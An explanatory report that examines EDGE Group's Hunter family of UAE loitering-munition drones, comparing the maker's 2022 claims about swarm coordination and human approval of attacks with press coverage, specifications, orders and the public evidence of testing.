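# EDGE Group's Hunter drones and the claim that they coordinate as a swarm

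## What are the Hunter drones, and who makes them?

Hunter is a family of small military drones from the United Arab Emirates (UAE). They can scout or serve as loitering munitions, which carry a warhead, wait over an area and then dive into a target, destroying themselves. The smallest is a 2 kg rotary-wing drone that a soldier launches by hand. The largest are 50 kg aircraft with petrol engines that launch from a container on a vehicle. The family comes up in arguments about autonomous weapons because of one model, the Hunter 2-S. The S stands for swarm, and the maker promotes the model as a drone that works in coordinated groups.

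Halcon, a UAE producer of guided weapons and unmanned aircraft, makes the Hunter drones. It belongs to EDGE Group, a defence conglomerate owned by the emirate of Abu Dhabi and formed in 2019 from existing UAE defence companies, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East war a boon for UAE defence giant with global ambitions* (2026). Monocle's *Edge Group, the defence conglomerate driving the UAE’s fast-growing arms industry* (2026) dates the merger to November 2019 and counts more than 20 companies in it. EDGE started with 2,600 employees and now has about 19,000. Its revenue in 2025 was $5.06 billion, and exports make up about 70 per cent of its yearly orders. Work on Hunter has since moved within the group, from Halcon towards a development unit named Advanced Concepts, so this report refers to both Halcon and EDGE as the maker.

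### Loitering munitions, swarms and three functions

A loitering munition can take off before it has a target, unlike a conventional missile, whose target is usually chosen before launch. Army Recognition's *IDEX 2021* (2021) describes how the munition circles near the target area for some time, searches, and attacks once it has located something to hit. The trade press also calls these weapons "suicide drones" and "kamikaze drones".

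EDGE writes on its product page for the *HUNTER 2-S*, the swarming model, that the drone flies itself to the area and searches there, and that a remote pilot then designates the target and starts the attack. This arrangement is called a human in the loop (EDGE writes "man in the loop"), which means that no attack begins until a person approves that attack. An autonomous weapon system, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human action once somebody has activated it.

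A swarm is a group of drones that exchange information and adjust to one another. Twenty drones flown by twenty pilots are not a swarm, nor are twenty drones that each follow a preset route at the same time. The term is still loose because drones can coordinate on different things, three of which are worth distinguishing for Hunter.

Formation keeping means that the drones track and hold their positions relative to one another. EDGE (2022) said in its release on the swarming model that the drones share information to do this. Target selection means deciding which object to attack, which EDGE's product page assigns to the remote pilot. Target allocation means deciding how many drones, and which ones, attack a target that has already been selected. Saeed Al Mansoori, then Halcon's chief executive, claimed that the drones can do this. The Defense Post's *UAE Unveils Hunter 2-S Swarming Drone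 in Abu Dhabi* (2022) quotes him as saying that the swarm determines how many drones should dive based on the target's size, shape and category.

None of the three implies the others. Drones can hold a perfect formation all the way to a target even if a person chose the target and how many drones would strike it. They could also divide targets among themselves without flying in formation. Film of drones flying in formation is therefore evidence only that they can keep formation.

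### Dates of unveiling

The Hunter family first appeared in public at the Dubai Airshow in November 2021. *Dubai Airshow 2021* (Parakala, 2021), published by the defence publisher Janes on 17 November, listed three fixed-wing models, the Hunter 2, Hunter 5 and Hunter 10, and one rotary-wing model. The numbers stand for the payload in kilograms. All four models navigated by GPS and optical means, and Halcon offered them for both reconnaissance and attack.

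Hunter did not debut at IDEX, the Abu Dhabi arms fair, in February 2021. In its release from the fair's opening day, EDGE (2021) announced four QX drones, the Shadow 25 and Shadow 50, a gliding kit for mortar rounds named Rash 2, and new versions of the RW-24, but no Hunter. The contents list of Army Recognition's video from the fair, *Loitering ammunition from UAE Adasi Halcon Edge QX Shadow family* (2021), doesn't include Hunter either, and lists the two Shadows as Halcon's exhibits. It would be easy to date Hunter to this fair by mistake, because EDGE billed the QX drones, which came from Halcon's sister company ADASI, as the first UAE-made "family of smart loitering munitions".

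EDGE then presented the swarming model in February 2022 at UMEX, an exhibition of unmanned systems in Abu Dhabi. In its release, EDGE referred only to "swarming drones" from the Hunter 2 series, but within days The Defense Post was using the name Hunter 2-S. Later that year, Shephard's *UAE eyes new loitering munition for its special forces* described the 2-S as an upgraded Hunter 2 that was heavier and faster and had new controls.

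Some early coverage confused the models. Shephard's *EDGE showcases Hunter-2 at UMEX* (2022) gave the "Hunter-2" the swarming drone's wingspan of 1.44 m. But the 2 kg weight, 400 g payload and hand launch it listed match the rotary-wing model, which Halcon sells as "Hunter".

On 13 November 2023, again at the Dubai Airshow, EDGE added the Hunter 2-SJ and the Hunter-N. According to the company's release, carried in EDR Magazine's *EDGE Group Launches Several Advanced Defence Solutions* (2023), the 2-SJ detects radar signals in order to attack electronic-warfare and command systems, and the Hunter-N is a variant for launch from naval vessels. The magazine's own report, *Dubai Air Show 2023* (2023), says the J stands for "Jammer" and the drone is meant to hunt enemy jammers, the transmitters that block an opponent's communications and navigation. The Hunter-N derives from the Hunter SP ("soldier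 portable"), so the SP was already in the range, although Army Recognition's *ExpoDefensa 2023* (2023) presented it as new.

*Dubai Airshow 2025* (Valpolini, 2025) describes the line-up as of November 2025. According to its headline, EDGE unveiled the Hunter family at that show, although it had actually done so four years earlier. Abdelhadi Besri, a programme manager at Advanced Concepts, named the Hunter SP, 2-S, N and 5/10 as the family's members. His list did not include the rotary-wing Hunter, the basic Hunter 2 or the 2-SJ. He did not say that EDGE had dropped them, and Army Technology's undated overview of the series still includes the 2-SJ. Besri also described the family as under development, which is hard to reconcile with EDR Magazine's statement two years earlier that the 2-S, 5 and 10 were already in production.

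### Models and specifications

The table below draws on the makers' own documents where they exist. Halcon's *HUNTER* (2022) and *HUNTER 2* (2022), both brochures from October 2022, cover the two smallest of the original models, and Halcon's *HUNTER 5 & HUNTER 10* (2023) covers the two largest. The figures for the 2-S and the SP come mainly from EDGE's product pages; the SP's is *HUNTER SP (SOLDIER PORTABLE)*. Most of the figures for the 2-SJ and the Hunter-N come from EDR Magazine, and the Hunter-N's range comes from Army Technology.

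| Model | Role | Take-off weight | Payload | Range | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter (rotary-wing) | Reconnaissance and attack | 2 kg | 0.4 kg | 5 km (radio link) | By hand |
| Hunter 2 | Reconnaissance and attack | 4.5 kg | 1.5 or 1.8 kg | 5 km (radio link) | Single tube on the ground |
| Hunter SP | Close-range reconnaissance and strike | 4 to 4.5 kg | 0.6 or 0.7 kg | Up to 30 km | Single portable tube; pods on a ground robot |
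| Hunter-N | Strikes on naval targets | 4.5 kg | 0.5 kg | Up to 30 km | Tubes on boats |
| Hunter 2-S | Reconnaissance and attack, in a swarm | Up to 13 kg | 2 kg | Up to 50 km | Tube launcher on a vehicle |
| Hunter 2-SJ | Attack on jammers and command systems | Up to 13 kg | 2 kg | 50 km (radio link) | From an aircraft, in one press report |
| Hunter 5 | Reconnaissance and attack | 50 kg | 5 kg | 100 km (radio link) | Container on a vehicle |
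| Hunter 10 | Reconnaissance and attack | 50 kg | 10 kg | Up to 100 km | Container on a vehicle |

The table gives two values where the sources disagree. One Halcon brochure lists both payloads for the Hunter 2, and EDGE's page for the SP gives 700 g in its heading and 0.6 kg in its specifications.

The farther a drone flies toward the limit in the range column, the less time it has to loiter, because both use the same battery or fuel. A Hunter 2-S cruising at 90 km/h takes about 33 minutes to cover 50 km, which leaves roughly 12 minutes of its 45-minute endurance for loitering. The Hunter-N has an endurance of 12 minutes at 140 km/h, enough to fly 28 km, so it cannot loiter at its advertised range of 30 km. The Hunter 5 and 10 reach the limit of their radio link in 50 minutes and could then loiter for more than an hour and a half.

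Both aircraft differ greatly from the 2021 models of the same names. The Hunter 10 that Parakala described had an electric motor, a wingspan of 4.2 m, an endurance of 40 minutes and a link range of 62 km. The current one has a petrol engine, a wingspan of 3.6 m, an endurance of 150 minutes and a link range of 100 km. The Hunter 5 has changed even more. In another Janes report, *Edge unveils Hunter 5 loitering munition prototype in test video*, Binnie describes the one exhibited in 2021 as a much smaller aircraft that appeared to be hand-launched. The Hunter 5 and Hunter 10 now share an airframe, but the Hunter 5 holds 32 litres of fuel and the Hunter 10 holds 25. Seven litres of petrol weigh about 5 kg, so the Hunter 5 in effect trades 5 kg of payload for 5 kg of fuel. Halcon says this extra fuel lets the Hunter 5 fly for 180 minutes, though Binnie noted that EDGE's own video gave 150.

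The Hunter 2-S also changed but kept its name. EDGE's release of February 2022 gave a weight of 8 kg and a wingspan of 1.44 m, and Halcon's *HUNTER 2-S* (2022), a brochure from October of that year, gave the same figures. By March 2023, a new brochure, Halcon's *HUNTER 2-S* (2023), described a considerably bigger aircraft.

| Hunter 2-S | October 2022 | March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off weight | 8 kg | Up to 13 kg |
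| Wingspan | 1.44 m | 2.2 m |
| Length | 1.25 m | 1.5 m |
| Payload | 2 kg | 2 kg |
| Cruising speed | 80 km/h | 90 km/h |
| Endurance | 30 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Radio link | 10 km | 50 km |
| Maximum altitude | 1,000 m | 3,000 ft (about 900 m) |

EDGE's product page and Army Technology both repeat the larger dimensions. Halcon did not explain the increase in either brochure. The payload stayed at 2 kg, so the extra 5 kg did not go into a heavier warhead. A larger battery would fit the longer endurance, but that is a guess. The first brochure lists a "2 kg fragmentation warhead", while the second includes the fuse and the safe-and-arm device (which prevents early detonation) in the 2 kg, so the warhead itself may have become slightly lighter.

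The date of the change matters for the swarm claim because EDGE and Al Mansoori were describing the 8 kg drone at UMEX in February 2022, while later orders and displays may concern the 13 kg one. Army Technology's page mixes the two versions, pairing the larger airframe with the 21-drone launcher from the first brochure, although Halcon had by then moved to a 64-drone launcher.

### Launch methods

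Most Hunters launch from a tube. The Hunter 2 uses a single tube that stands on the ground, and the SP uses one that a soldier can carry. For the 2-S, Halcon mounts a block of tubes on the back of an armoured or artillery vehicle. Each 2-S weighs up to 27 kg in its canister, about twice its weight in flight. The wings fold to fit inside the tube. EDR Magazine reports that on the 2-SJ they swing forward after launch, while the tail surfaces swing back and the propeller blades open.

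EDGE said in a February 2023 release that vehicle-mounted containers carry the heavier models, the 2-S, the 5 and the 10. Army Recognition's *Edge Group from UAE Offers HUNTER 10 Loitering Munition to Armed Forces* (2024) specifies a standard 20-foot shipping container for the Hunter 10, with a launcher that weighs up to five tonnes and tilts up to 45 degrees. Halcon's earlier brochure lists four tonnes and 25 degrees. EDGE's product page, *HUNTER 10*, uses both "tube" and "container" for the same drone, so the two are not really alternatives here. In the promotional image of the Hunter 5, Binnie also saw what was probably a rocket booster, which would push the aircraft off its rail or out of its canister.

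Only the rotary-wing Hunter is launched by hand. At sea, the Hunter-N launches from the same kind of tube as the SP, mounted singly or in clusters depending on deck space. One drone and its launcher together weigh 9 kg, light enough for very small boats, including unmanned ones. Novichkov (2024), in *UMEX 2024*, reported a tracked ground robot, the THeMIS from EDGE's Estonian subsidiary Milrem Robotics, carrying fourteen Hunter SPs in two pods.

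The only evidence for air launch is a statement in EDR Magazine's November 2023 report that the Hunter 2-SJ is "designed to be air-launched" and light enough for tactical unmanned aircraft to carry. EDGE has not confirmed this and did not mention it in its release on the drone. In 2025 Besri said that EDGE's munitions "can be launched from land, sea, or air", but he was talking about the whole portfolio, which includes cruise missiles for unmanned aircraft. There is no sign of air launch for the Hunter 2-S, the swarming model. EDGE called the swarming drones "ground-launched" in 2022, and its current product page lists a tube and a mobile launcher.

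## What did EDGE say the drones could do together, and how was it reported?

EDGE and Halcon made most of their claims about coordination over three days in February 2022, as the UMEX exhibition opened in Abu Dhabi. In different statements, they said the drones could share information, make decisions together and receive missions over a common channel. None of the published statements from those days mentions a person approving an attack, though EDGE's later descriptions do.

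### The maker's statements

The 20 February release is the vaguest. In it, EDGE wrote that the drones share information "to track and maintain their relative positions, and to effectively engage targets". Maintaining relative positions means keeping formation, but "effectively engage targets" could mean anything from arriving together to choosing what to hit. EDGE also described the drones as "being directed to their target" without identifying who or what directs them, and it gave no swarm size.

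Al Mansoori, Halcon's chief executive, went further the next day in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Swarming drones in Abu Dhabi* (2022). Once a target is identified, he said, "a decision is made among the swarm" on how many drones should destroy it, "like two or four or five", and the drones then dive. The claim about target allocation comes from this interview. Al Mansoori did not explain whether software on the drones or a person watching video identifies the target.

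Al Mansoori gave a different description to Agnes Helou, then a Middle East correspondent for Defense News. He told her that a "certain algorithm" lets the drones communicate through a "main channel" that reaches all of them, "giving each of them a certain mission to fly to the target". He said the channel also helps them keep their flight profile when they split into smaller groups for an attack, and that the drones carry friend-or-foe identification systems. Such systems usually recognise friendly forces by a coded radio reply, so a missing reply does not prove that a vehicle is hostile. Al Mansoori did not explain what part these systems play in choosing targets.

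*How UAE-made drone swarms can defeat enemy ground targets*, Gupta's article for the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, quotes two other employees. Khalifa Al Tamimi, a design engineer at Halcon, said that drones in communication can cover more ground and identify targets faster, and that if one "misses the target, other drones will be able to identify it". "Misses" could mean that the drone fails to hit the target or fails to notice it. If he meant the second, he was describing a shared search, not a repeated attack. Miles Chambers, a director of business development at EDGE, argued that an attacker needs to launch several drones at once because many countries are investing in defences against them. His argument would hold even if the drones did not communicate.

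The boldest claim appeared in *The Hunter 2-S*, an undated article, evidently from 2022, in the UAE military magazine Al Jundi. According to the article, the AI that keeps the drones in position can also identify targets "by their shape and density", judge whether to strike them directly or close by, and assign the number of drones. The article does not mention a person approving attacks. It is a weak source for such a large claim because it does not attribute the claim to anyone at Halcon, and it gives the drone's take-off weight as 2 kg, which is the weight of the warhead alone.

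EDGE described both coordination and human approval in September 2023, when its subsidiary Milrem Robotics exhibited a ground robot carrying the 2-S. EDGE (2023) wrote that the drone can follow a flight plan, coordinate with others in the swarm and loiter while "seeking and classifying targets until engagement by a man-in-the-loop". "Classifying" is a stronger word than any in the 2022 release because it means the drones recognise what they find. EDGE's current product page for the Halcon drone describes a remote pilot designating the target and activating the attack, but it does not mention swarming apart from the S in the drone's name.

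Army Technology's overview mentions both the swarm and the remote pilot. Its sentence about the pilot is nearly the same as EDGE's, so it probably repeats the company's account rather than independently confirming it. EDR Magazine reported a similar arrangement for the related Hunter 2-SJ, in which an operator assesses the data the drone sends back, designates the jammer as a target and clears the drone to attack. The magazine said the 2-SJ can also join a swarm of 2-S drones, but did not explain whether one clearance would then cover the whole group.

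### Shared decisions, a common channel and human approval

Researchers had described most of these arrangements before Hunter existed. Scharre (2015), in *Commanding the Swarm*, describes models ranging from centralised to decentralised. Under centralised control, the drones send information to a central planner, which assigns each a task. Under hierarchical control, "squad" leaders direct small groups and take orders from above. Under coordination by consensus, the drones communicate and settle on a solution by voting or by a kind of auction. In the most decentralised model, coordination emerges as each drone reacts to its neighbours, as birds do in a flock.

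A central planner may reach a good plan quickly, but it needs a lot of bandwidth to collect data and send out instructions. Drones that decide among themselves can react faster and have no single controller for an enemy to disable or hijack, but Scharre notes that people may find it harder to predict what a fully decentralised swarm will do.

Al Mansoori's descriptions to two reporters may refer to the same system. He told one about a "decision made among the swarm", which sounds like consensus, and the other about a channel that gives each drone a mission, which sounds like central planning. A channel only carries messages, so something has to work out the missions first. That could be a computer on the launch vehicle, one drone acting as leader, or all the drones negotiating over a shared frequency. Negotiation would fit both descriptions. A leader drone would also roughly fit both, because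 the decision would be made inside the swarm and sent out as individual missions. *Robotic Swarms* (2020), a brief from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, includes this leader-follower model among its methods of coordination.

UNIDIR also distinguishes the instructions people give a swarm from how the swarm divides the work. Human approval is part of the instructions, while shared decisions and central planning are ways of dividing the work.

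Suppose twelve drones are circling above three vehicles, one large and two small. The table shows who takes each step according to Al Mansoori's interviews with Breaking Defense (shared decision) and Defense News (common channel), and according to EDGE's product page (human approval).

| Step | Shared decision | Common channel | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the area | Not stated | Not stated | The drones |
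| Recognise the three vehicles | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Decide which vehicles to attack | Not stated | Not stated | The remote pilot |
| Decide how many drones attack each vehicle | The drones together | Whatever issues the missions | Not stated |
| Decide which drones go | Not stated, but presumably the drones | Whatever issues the missions | Not stated |
| Start the attack | The drones | Not stated | The remote pilot |

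If the drones made the decision jointly, they might assign four of the group to the large vehicle and two to each small one, leaving four in the air. A central planner could make the same assignments and send each drone its mission over the common channel. An observer on the ground would see eight dives either way and could not tell which method had produced them.

The remote pilot separately decides whether any of these vehicles should be attacked. If the pilot designates only the large one, four drones dive and eight keep circling, however the system picked those four. Human approval is therefore compatible with both ways of allocating drones. Scharre expected mixtures like this, in which different models handle different decisions and a human controller approves high-risk actions such as the use of force, and EDGE's 2023 release describes such a mixture.

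A shared decision among the drones is harder to combine with central planning if both are supposed to settle how many drones go to each vehicle. The two could coexist if they handled different decisions or different phases of a flight. For instance, a planner on the ground might send the group to an area, where the drones might divide the vehicles among themselves.

The most direct conflict is in the last row of the table. In Al Mansoori's account, the drones begin to dive after settling on how many will attack, whereas on the product page the pilot starts the attack. Both can be true if the pilot approves first and the drones settle on a number afterwards, but then the pilot approves an attack before knowing whether two drones or five will carry it out. The accounts may also differ because Halcon changed the arrangement when it enlarged the drone.

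EDGE has not published the algorithm or disclosed where it runs, so outsiders cannot tell which reading is right. It has also not explained what happens when a radio link fails, when the methods would differ even if they looked alike in normal flight. A drone that lost contact with a central planner would receive no new missions, while drones that decide among themselves could continue as long as they could reach one another. If every attack needs approval, losing the pilot's link should prevent any attack not already approved, but EDGE has not confirmed this. The product page lists a single communication range, without distinguishing the pilot's link from the links between drones.

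It is also unclear whether the pilot approves each dive, each vehicle or a group of targets at once. This matters more as the swarm grows, because one person could plausibly follow four drones on separate video feeds but would struggle to follow 36. UNIDIR considers direct control of the individual robots in a swarm counterproductive and most likely impossible, and expects human involvement to shift towards the swarm as a whole.

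Al Mansoori's allocation claim was ambitious for its time, though other developers were pursuing the same idea. UNIDIR's 2020 survey gives a DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) project and the Turkish company STM's Kargu drone as examples of weapons that "autonomously distribute targets among themselves". According to UNIDIR, none of the military swarm projects it listed was said to be operational.

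### How many drones?

Al Mansoori told Helou that the system could launch and control 36 drones. Helou reported that each launcher held 21 and that the company was aiming to launch up to 70 from one truck with three launchers. Three launchers of 21 hold 63, so the figure of 70 was either rounded or based on a larger launcher.

The figure of 36 does not match the launchers either, since one holds 21 drones and two hold 42. It could be a limit on how many drones the software can manage, but Al Mansoori did not say so. It probably did not come from flights of the complete system, which Halcon did not plan to test until 2023.

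Other publications gave 21 as the size of the swarm itself. Shephard, reporting from a special-forces exhibition in Jordan later in 2022, wrote that the drone "can be operated in a swarm of up to 21 units". Al Jundi also put the formation at up to 21 and mentioned plans for more. The launcher also holds 21 drones, so it seems more likely that somebody mistook its capacity for the swarm's limit than that Halcon lowered its figure from 36.

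The capacity of a launcher, including the 64-drone launcher that Halcon adopted later, shows how many drones can take off from it, but not how many can coordinate in the air. A photograph of Milrem's ground robot suggested a load of only four drones, according to Breaking Defense's *In a first, UAE's loitering munitions integrated on a European unmanned ground* (2023). Four drones could still be a swarm if they coordinated, because UNIDIR sets no minimum above two.

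### The press coverage

Much of the coverage in February 2022 was EDGE's own release. EDR Magazine carried the EDGE text on 20 February under the byline of one of its journalists. Army Recognition (2022) added a photograph it had taken at the exhibition. *Swarming Drones Application for UAS Unveiled* (Rees, 2022) is a nearly identical version on the website Unmanned Systems Technology. These articles preserve what EDGE wrote, but together they provide only one statement.

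Some reporters made clear that they were passing on a claim. Osborne used "claims" in the headline of his Aviation Week report, *UAE's Edge Group Claims Drone Swarm Capability*, and wrote that EDGE "says it has developed" the capability. Tingley (2022) wrote in *UAE Shows Off A Compact Box Launcher Concept*, for The War Zone, that the drones "are claimed to be able to" fly in formation and carry out cooperative attacks. He added that he did not know how far development had progressed.

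The National was less consistent in attributing claims to EDGE. Its article *UAE defence company Edge unveils aerial drone swarms to overwhelm enemy targets* (2022) attributed the technical description to EDGE's release. The same article reported that Mohammed Al Bawardi, the UAE's minister of state for defence affairs, had called in his opening speech at UMEX for human oversight of any AI application. EDGE's release from that day has no equivalent passage. A day later, Gupta wrote in the same newspaper that the drones "have the ability to communicate and swarm", without attributing the claim.

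Breaking Defense, Defense News and The National also published interviews with the company that week. Only Helou, in Defense News, reported on testing. Al Mansoori told her that a single drone had just made its first flight from the tube, that production was due by 2025, and that there was no contract yet. Her article answered much of the question that Tingley had left open. It also made clear that in February 2022 Halcon was describing a system that, at least as a complete swarm, it still intended to build.

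A photo caption in Breaking Defense's 2022 article said, citing the company, that the Hunter 2 "is now capable of swarming". The article itself used the future tense, saying the drones "will use" AI to share information and fly in formation. A week later, The Defense Post stated without attribution that the swarm "can share tracking and positional information". It also reused Al Mansoori's words about the shared decision without crediting Breaking Defense, and wrongly called him the chief executive of EDGE. He headed Halcon, and EDGE's chief executive was Faisal Al Bannai, whom Shephard had interviewed three months earlier. Tingley credited the Breaking Defense interview but made the same mistake about Al Mansoori's job.

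Wodecki (2022) changed the substance of the claim in *UAE Defense Contractor Unveils Autonomous ‘Suicide Drone’ Swarm System*, an article for AI Business. He described a system "designed to autonomously attach to targets", where "attach" is presumably a slip for "attack". He also wrote that a sensor under the drone's nose can "select" targets, which neither EDGE's release nor Al Mansoori's published interviews had claimed. The idea may have come from Tingley, who had mentioned the sensor and, in a separate passage on loitering munitions in general, written that they need sensors to select targets. If Wodecki joined the two remarks, he turned a general explanation into a specific ability of the Hunter 2-S.

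Helou's more cautious article also lost some of its attribution when Bijlsma summarised it for Finabel, an organisation of European armies, in *UAE’s Halcon Introduces New Swarming Drone System*. Bijlsma presented the control of 36 drones as fact, whereas Helou had attributed the claim to Al Mansoori. Where he had mentioned friend-or-foe equipment, she described a system that "distinguishes between enemies and allies". She did include the single-drone flight and the plans for testing.

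Tingley, Wodecki and The Defense Post all repeated the quotation about the shared decision, and Lieber Institute's *Hunter 2-S Swarming Attack Drones* (2022), a legal analysis, based its description of the swarm on it. Of these later articles, only Bijlsma's repeated the "main channel". Readers were therefore much more likely to learn that the drones decide among themselves than that something assigns each of them a mission, although both descriptions came from the same executive in the same week.

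By September 2023, Breaking Defense was stating without attribution that each 2-S drone "can share data and communicate with the others". The article cited Ryan Bohl, a Middle East analyst at the risk-intelligence firm RANE, who said that the tactical value of drone swarms was still somewhat in question. He also saw the drone's short range as a disadvantage, because a ground robot would have to carry it close to the enemy. The article included no outside assessment of whether the drones could coordinate as EDGE claimed.

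## What has been shown, bought and built since 2022?

When EDGE unveiled the Hunter 2-S in February 2022, it had reported only one flight, the single-drone launch that Al Mansoori described to Helou. The drone left the tube, spread its wings, started its engine and flew. Al Mansoori called the trial a success but said Halcon still had to "develop the flying performance". The UAE armed forces had shown interest, he said, but Halcon did not plan to test the complete system until the following year.

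That flight tested whether a drone could leave its tube, unfold its wings, start its motor and settle into stable flight. It could not test coordination, because the drone had no other drone to exchange information with. Testing formation keeping takes at least two drones, which must measure the gap between them and correct it when wind or a turn pushes one out of place. Testing target allocation takes several drones and several targets of different sizes, and someone would have to check that the drones' software, not a person on the ground, decided how many drones went to each target. Halcon may have tested its swarm software in simulation or on other aircraft, but it has not described any such work.

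The drone that flew was probably also the original 8 kg version. The later 13 kg version would have needed new launch and flight tests even if the software stayed the same, but EDGE has not published an account of the 13 kg version's first flight.

### The order from the UAE armed forces

The first contract came a year after the unveiling, at the IDEX arms fair in February 2023. Tawazun Council, which manages procurement for the UAE armed forces, announced that it had awarded Halcon AED 1.1 billion (about $300 million) for Hunter loitering munitions (Binnie, 2023, *IDEX 2023*). It was one of several contracts for EDGE weapons from the fair's first two days, worth AED 9.27 billion in total. The order covers the Hunter 2-S, 5 and 10, according to EDGE's release, *EDGE Awarded Contract Worth AED 1.1 Billion to Supply HUNTER Loitering Munitions*. Neither source gives the number of drones, the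 split between models or a delivery date.

Tawazun's announcement is one of the few sources on the Hunter drones that comes from the buyer rather than the seller. It confirms that the armed forces wanted the drones, but not that anyone had seen them coordinate. The order came in the year Halcon had planned to first test the complete system, so the buyer had either watched earlier trials in private or ordered a swarm that Halcon had not yet tested. Governments often order weapons that are still in development. The UAE also had an industrial reason to buy, since Abu Dhabi owns EDGE, and Al Mansoori linked the Hunter series to the government's "Make it in the Emirates" programme.

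The model named in an announced order may also not be delivered. In November 2023, EDGE announced that the UAE defence ministry had ordered 100 Reach-S drones, a much larger aircraft that Halcon had unveiled two years earlier. By February 2025, EDGE's chairman, Faisal Al Bannai, was promoting a cheaper drone in the same category and told Janes (2025), "We are killing the Reach-S". EDGE's current chief executive, Hamad Al Marar, has since told Janes that the Reach-S is still on offer.

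### A price of $29,000

Al Bannai also said at IDEX that EDGE would sell the tube-launched "Hunter S" for $29,000, and that competitors charged between $110,000 and $170,000 for the same performance (Binnie, 2023). The competitors' prices exclude the launcher and control system, so EDGE's presumably does too.

Binnie's "Hunter S" is more likely to be the 2-S than the basic Hunter 2. No Hunter model has exactly that name, but the 2-S shares the letter, and EDGE was exhibiting it at the fair. However, Binnie also wrote that Halcon had launched the "Hunter S" at the Dubai Airshow in 2021, three months before the 2-S appeared, and the tube-launched drone of similar size at that show was the basic Hunter 2. The 2-S still fits better because a mistaken launch date is easier to explain than an added S.

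If the price does apply to the 2-S, the whole AED 1.1 billion would buy about 10,000 of them. The actual number must be well below that, because the order also includes the larger Hunter 5 and 10 and presumably launchers and control stations. The low price matters for swarming because an attacker who sends several drones at one target loses all of them. It would matter just as much if a crew launched the drones together but they did not coordinate.

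### On a ground robot

In September 2023, Milrem Robotics exhibited its THeMIS ground robot with the Hunter 2-S at DSEI, an arms fair in London. EDGE had bought a majority stake in the Estonian company months earlier. The two companies gave the drone's cruising speed as 25 metres per second and its endurance as 45 minutes, which match those of the larger version.

In a company release quoted by Breaking Defense, Jüri Pajuste, Milrem's head of research and development, said troops could send the robot towards the enemy line so that its drones could reach nearby targets sooner or search farther behind the line. The drones wouldn't have to coordinate to do this. The exhibit showed that the launch tubes fit on the vehicle, but neither company reported launching a drone from it.

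### In production or under development?

EDGE's managers and the trade press have given four accounts of how far along the Hunter drones were, and the accounts do not show steady progress.

| Date | Source | Status of the drones |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Al Bannai, to Shephard | Hunter drones ready for delivery in the second half of 2022 |
| February 2022 | Al Mansoori, to Helou | Hunter 2-S in production by 2025, after a full test in 2023 |
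| November 2023 | EDR Magazine | Hunter 2-S, 5 and 10 "already in production" for the UAE armed forces |
| November 2025 | Besri, to Valpolini | Hunter family, including the 2-S, under development |

Al Bannai's forecast to Shephard predates the 2-S, so it may have concerned only the models then on display. EDR Magazine gave no source for its November 2023 statement, and the statement is hard to reconcile with what EDGE later published about the Hunter 5.

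EDGE posted a video of the Hunter 5's first test flight on its website and dated the flight to that month, nine months after the order. Binnie describes a prototype with a fixed undercarriage and wings that did not fold. Somebody started its petrol engine by hand, and it took off and flew around the runway. The advertised Hunter 5 launches from a container, so it has folding wings and no wheels. The flight therefore tested the engine and basic handling, but not the container launch.

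If the Hunter 5 first flew in November 2023, Halcon is very unlikely to have been producing finished ones by then. "In production" may have meant that Halcon had started making parts or setting up a factory line, or only that it was working on the contract. EDR Magazine described all three models this way, so the same doubt applies to the 2-S. The 2-S could still have been further along, because it is much smaller and a version of it had flown 21 months earlier.

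The 2025 account comes from Besri, the programme manager at Advanced Concepts, EDGE's development unit. He told Valpolini that the unit wanted to hand drones to EDGE's factories at technology readiness level 6 or 7, and had previously done so earlier in development. The scale runs from 1, a basic principle, to 9, a system proven in use, and a prototype reaches level 6 when it works in realistic conditions. Halcon could therefore have been building one version of the 2-S while Advanced Concepts worked on the next. Besri also said that EDGE had started with off-the-shelf components in many areas and was now designing its own, which would give it a reason to rework a drone already in production. Alternatively, production of the 2-S may not have begun. An announcement of deliveries would settle the question, but EDGE has not made one.

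### No public record of a swarm flight

No public video, trial report or official account shows several Hunter 2-S drones flying together. EDGE has not announced whether the full-system test planned for 2023 took place, and no outside reporter has described watching such a test.

EDGE could hold a swarm test at X-Range, its site on a remote island, where the Hunter 5 flew. The range covers about 350 square kilometres, and Monocle lists drone swarm exercises among the activities it can host. Harry Rose, a sales manager at the company that runs the range, said customers can book a simple test within five days. EDGE could easily have flown a swarm there without outsiders seeing it, and it may have military reasons for keeping the results private. But it has published film of a lone Hunter 5 prototype circling a runway, so it does not keep all its Hunter tests secret.

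Other developers have published more. *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes a demonstration video in which ten quadcopters take off in formation and send footage to operators on the ground. *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test* (Defence Industry Europe) reports that one operator used software from the company Auterion to strike three targets at once in a live-fire test in Florida. The operator assigned the objectives and authorised the strikes, while the software handled navigation, formation control and guidance.

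Both accounts rely on material from the developers, and neither test would have confirmed Al Mansoori's boldest claim, that the drones themselves decide how many should attack a target. The accounts do show that a developer can publish evidence of several drones working together without revealing its algorithm.

A film could also show how the drones form a group after leaving the launcher one by one. Halcon wrote in its March 2023 brochure that the launcher can release all 64 drones within five minutes, or roughly one every five seconds. At cruising speed, the first drone would be about 7.5 km away when the last one left its tube. To fly as one group, the early drones would have to circle and wait, using up to a ninth of their 45-minute endurance, or the drones would have to join up on the way. The older launcher fired faster. Army Technology's *Hunter 2-S Autonomous Aerial Loitering Munition,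 UAE* gives 21 drones within 60 seconds, which would put the first about 1.5 km ahead of the last.

### Exports and the 2026 war

The UAE is the only publicly known buyer of the Hunter 2-S. In 2022, Halcon hinted to Shephard that the UAE's Presidential Guard would be among the first customers, but the order announced in 2023 did not specify a unit. *Serbia orders loitering munitions from UAE* (Bozinovski, 2023) cites a Serbian newspaper report that Serbia was the first foreign country to order EDGE loitering munitions. Al Marar later confirmed to Janes that Serbia's agreement covers the Shadow 25, the Shadow 50 and a drone called the SM-2, but he did not mention Hunter.

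Iran began attacking the UAE on 28 February 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran. By 4 May, UAE air defences had engaged 2,260 drones and 578 missiles, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE-made jammers stopped 85% of Iranian drones amid nearly 3,000 attacks* (2026). Breaking Defense's *EDGE CEO talks company's role in Iran conflict, plus future partnerships* (2026) reports that a reporter asked Al Marar exactly which systems EDGE considered proven. He named SKYSHIELD and NAVCONTROL, which jam drones' radio links or satellite navigation, and said that the rest was "part of the UAE inventory".

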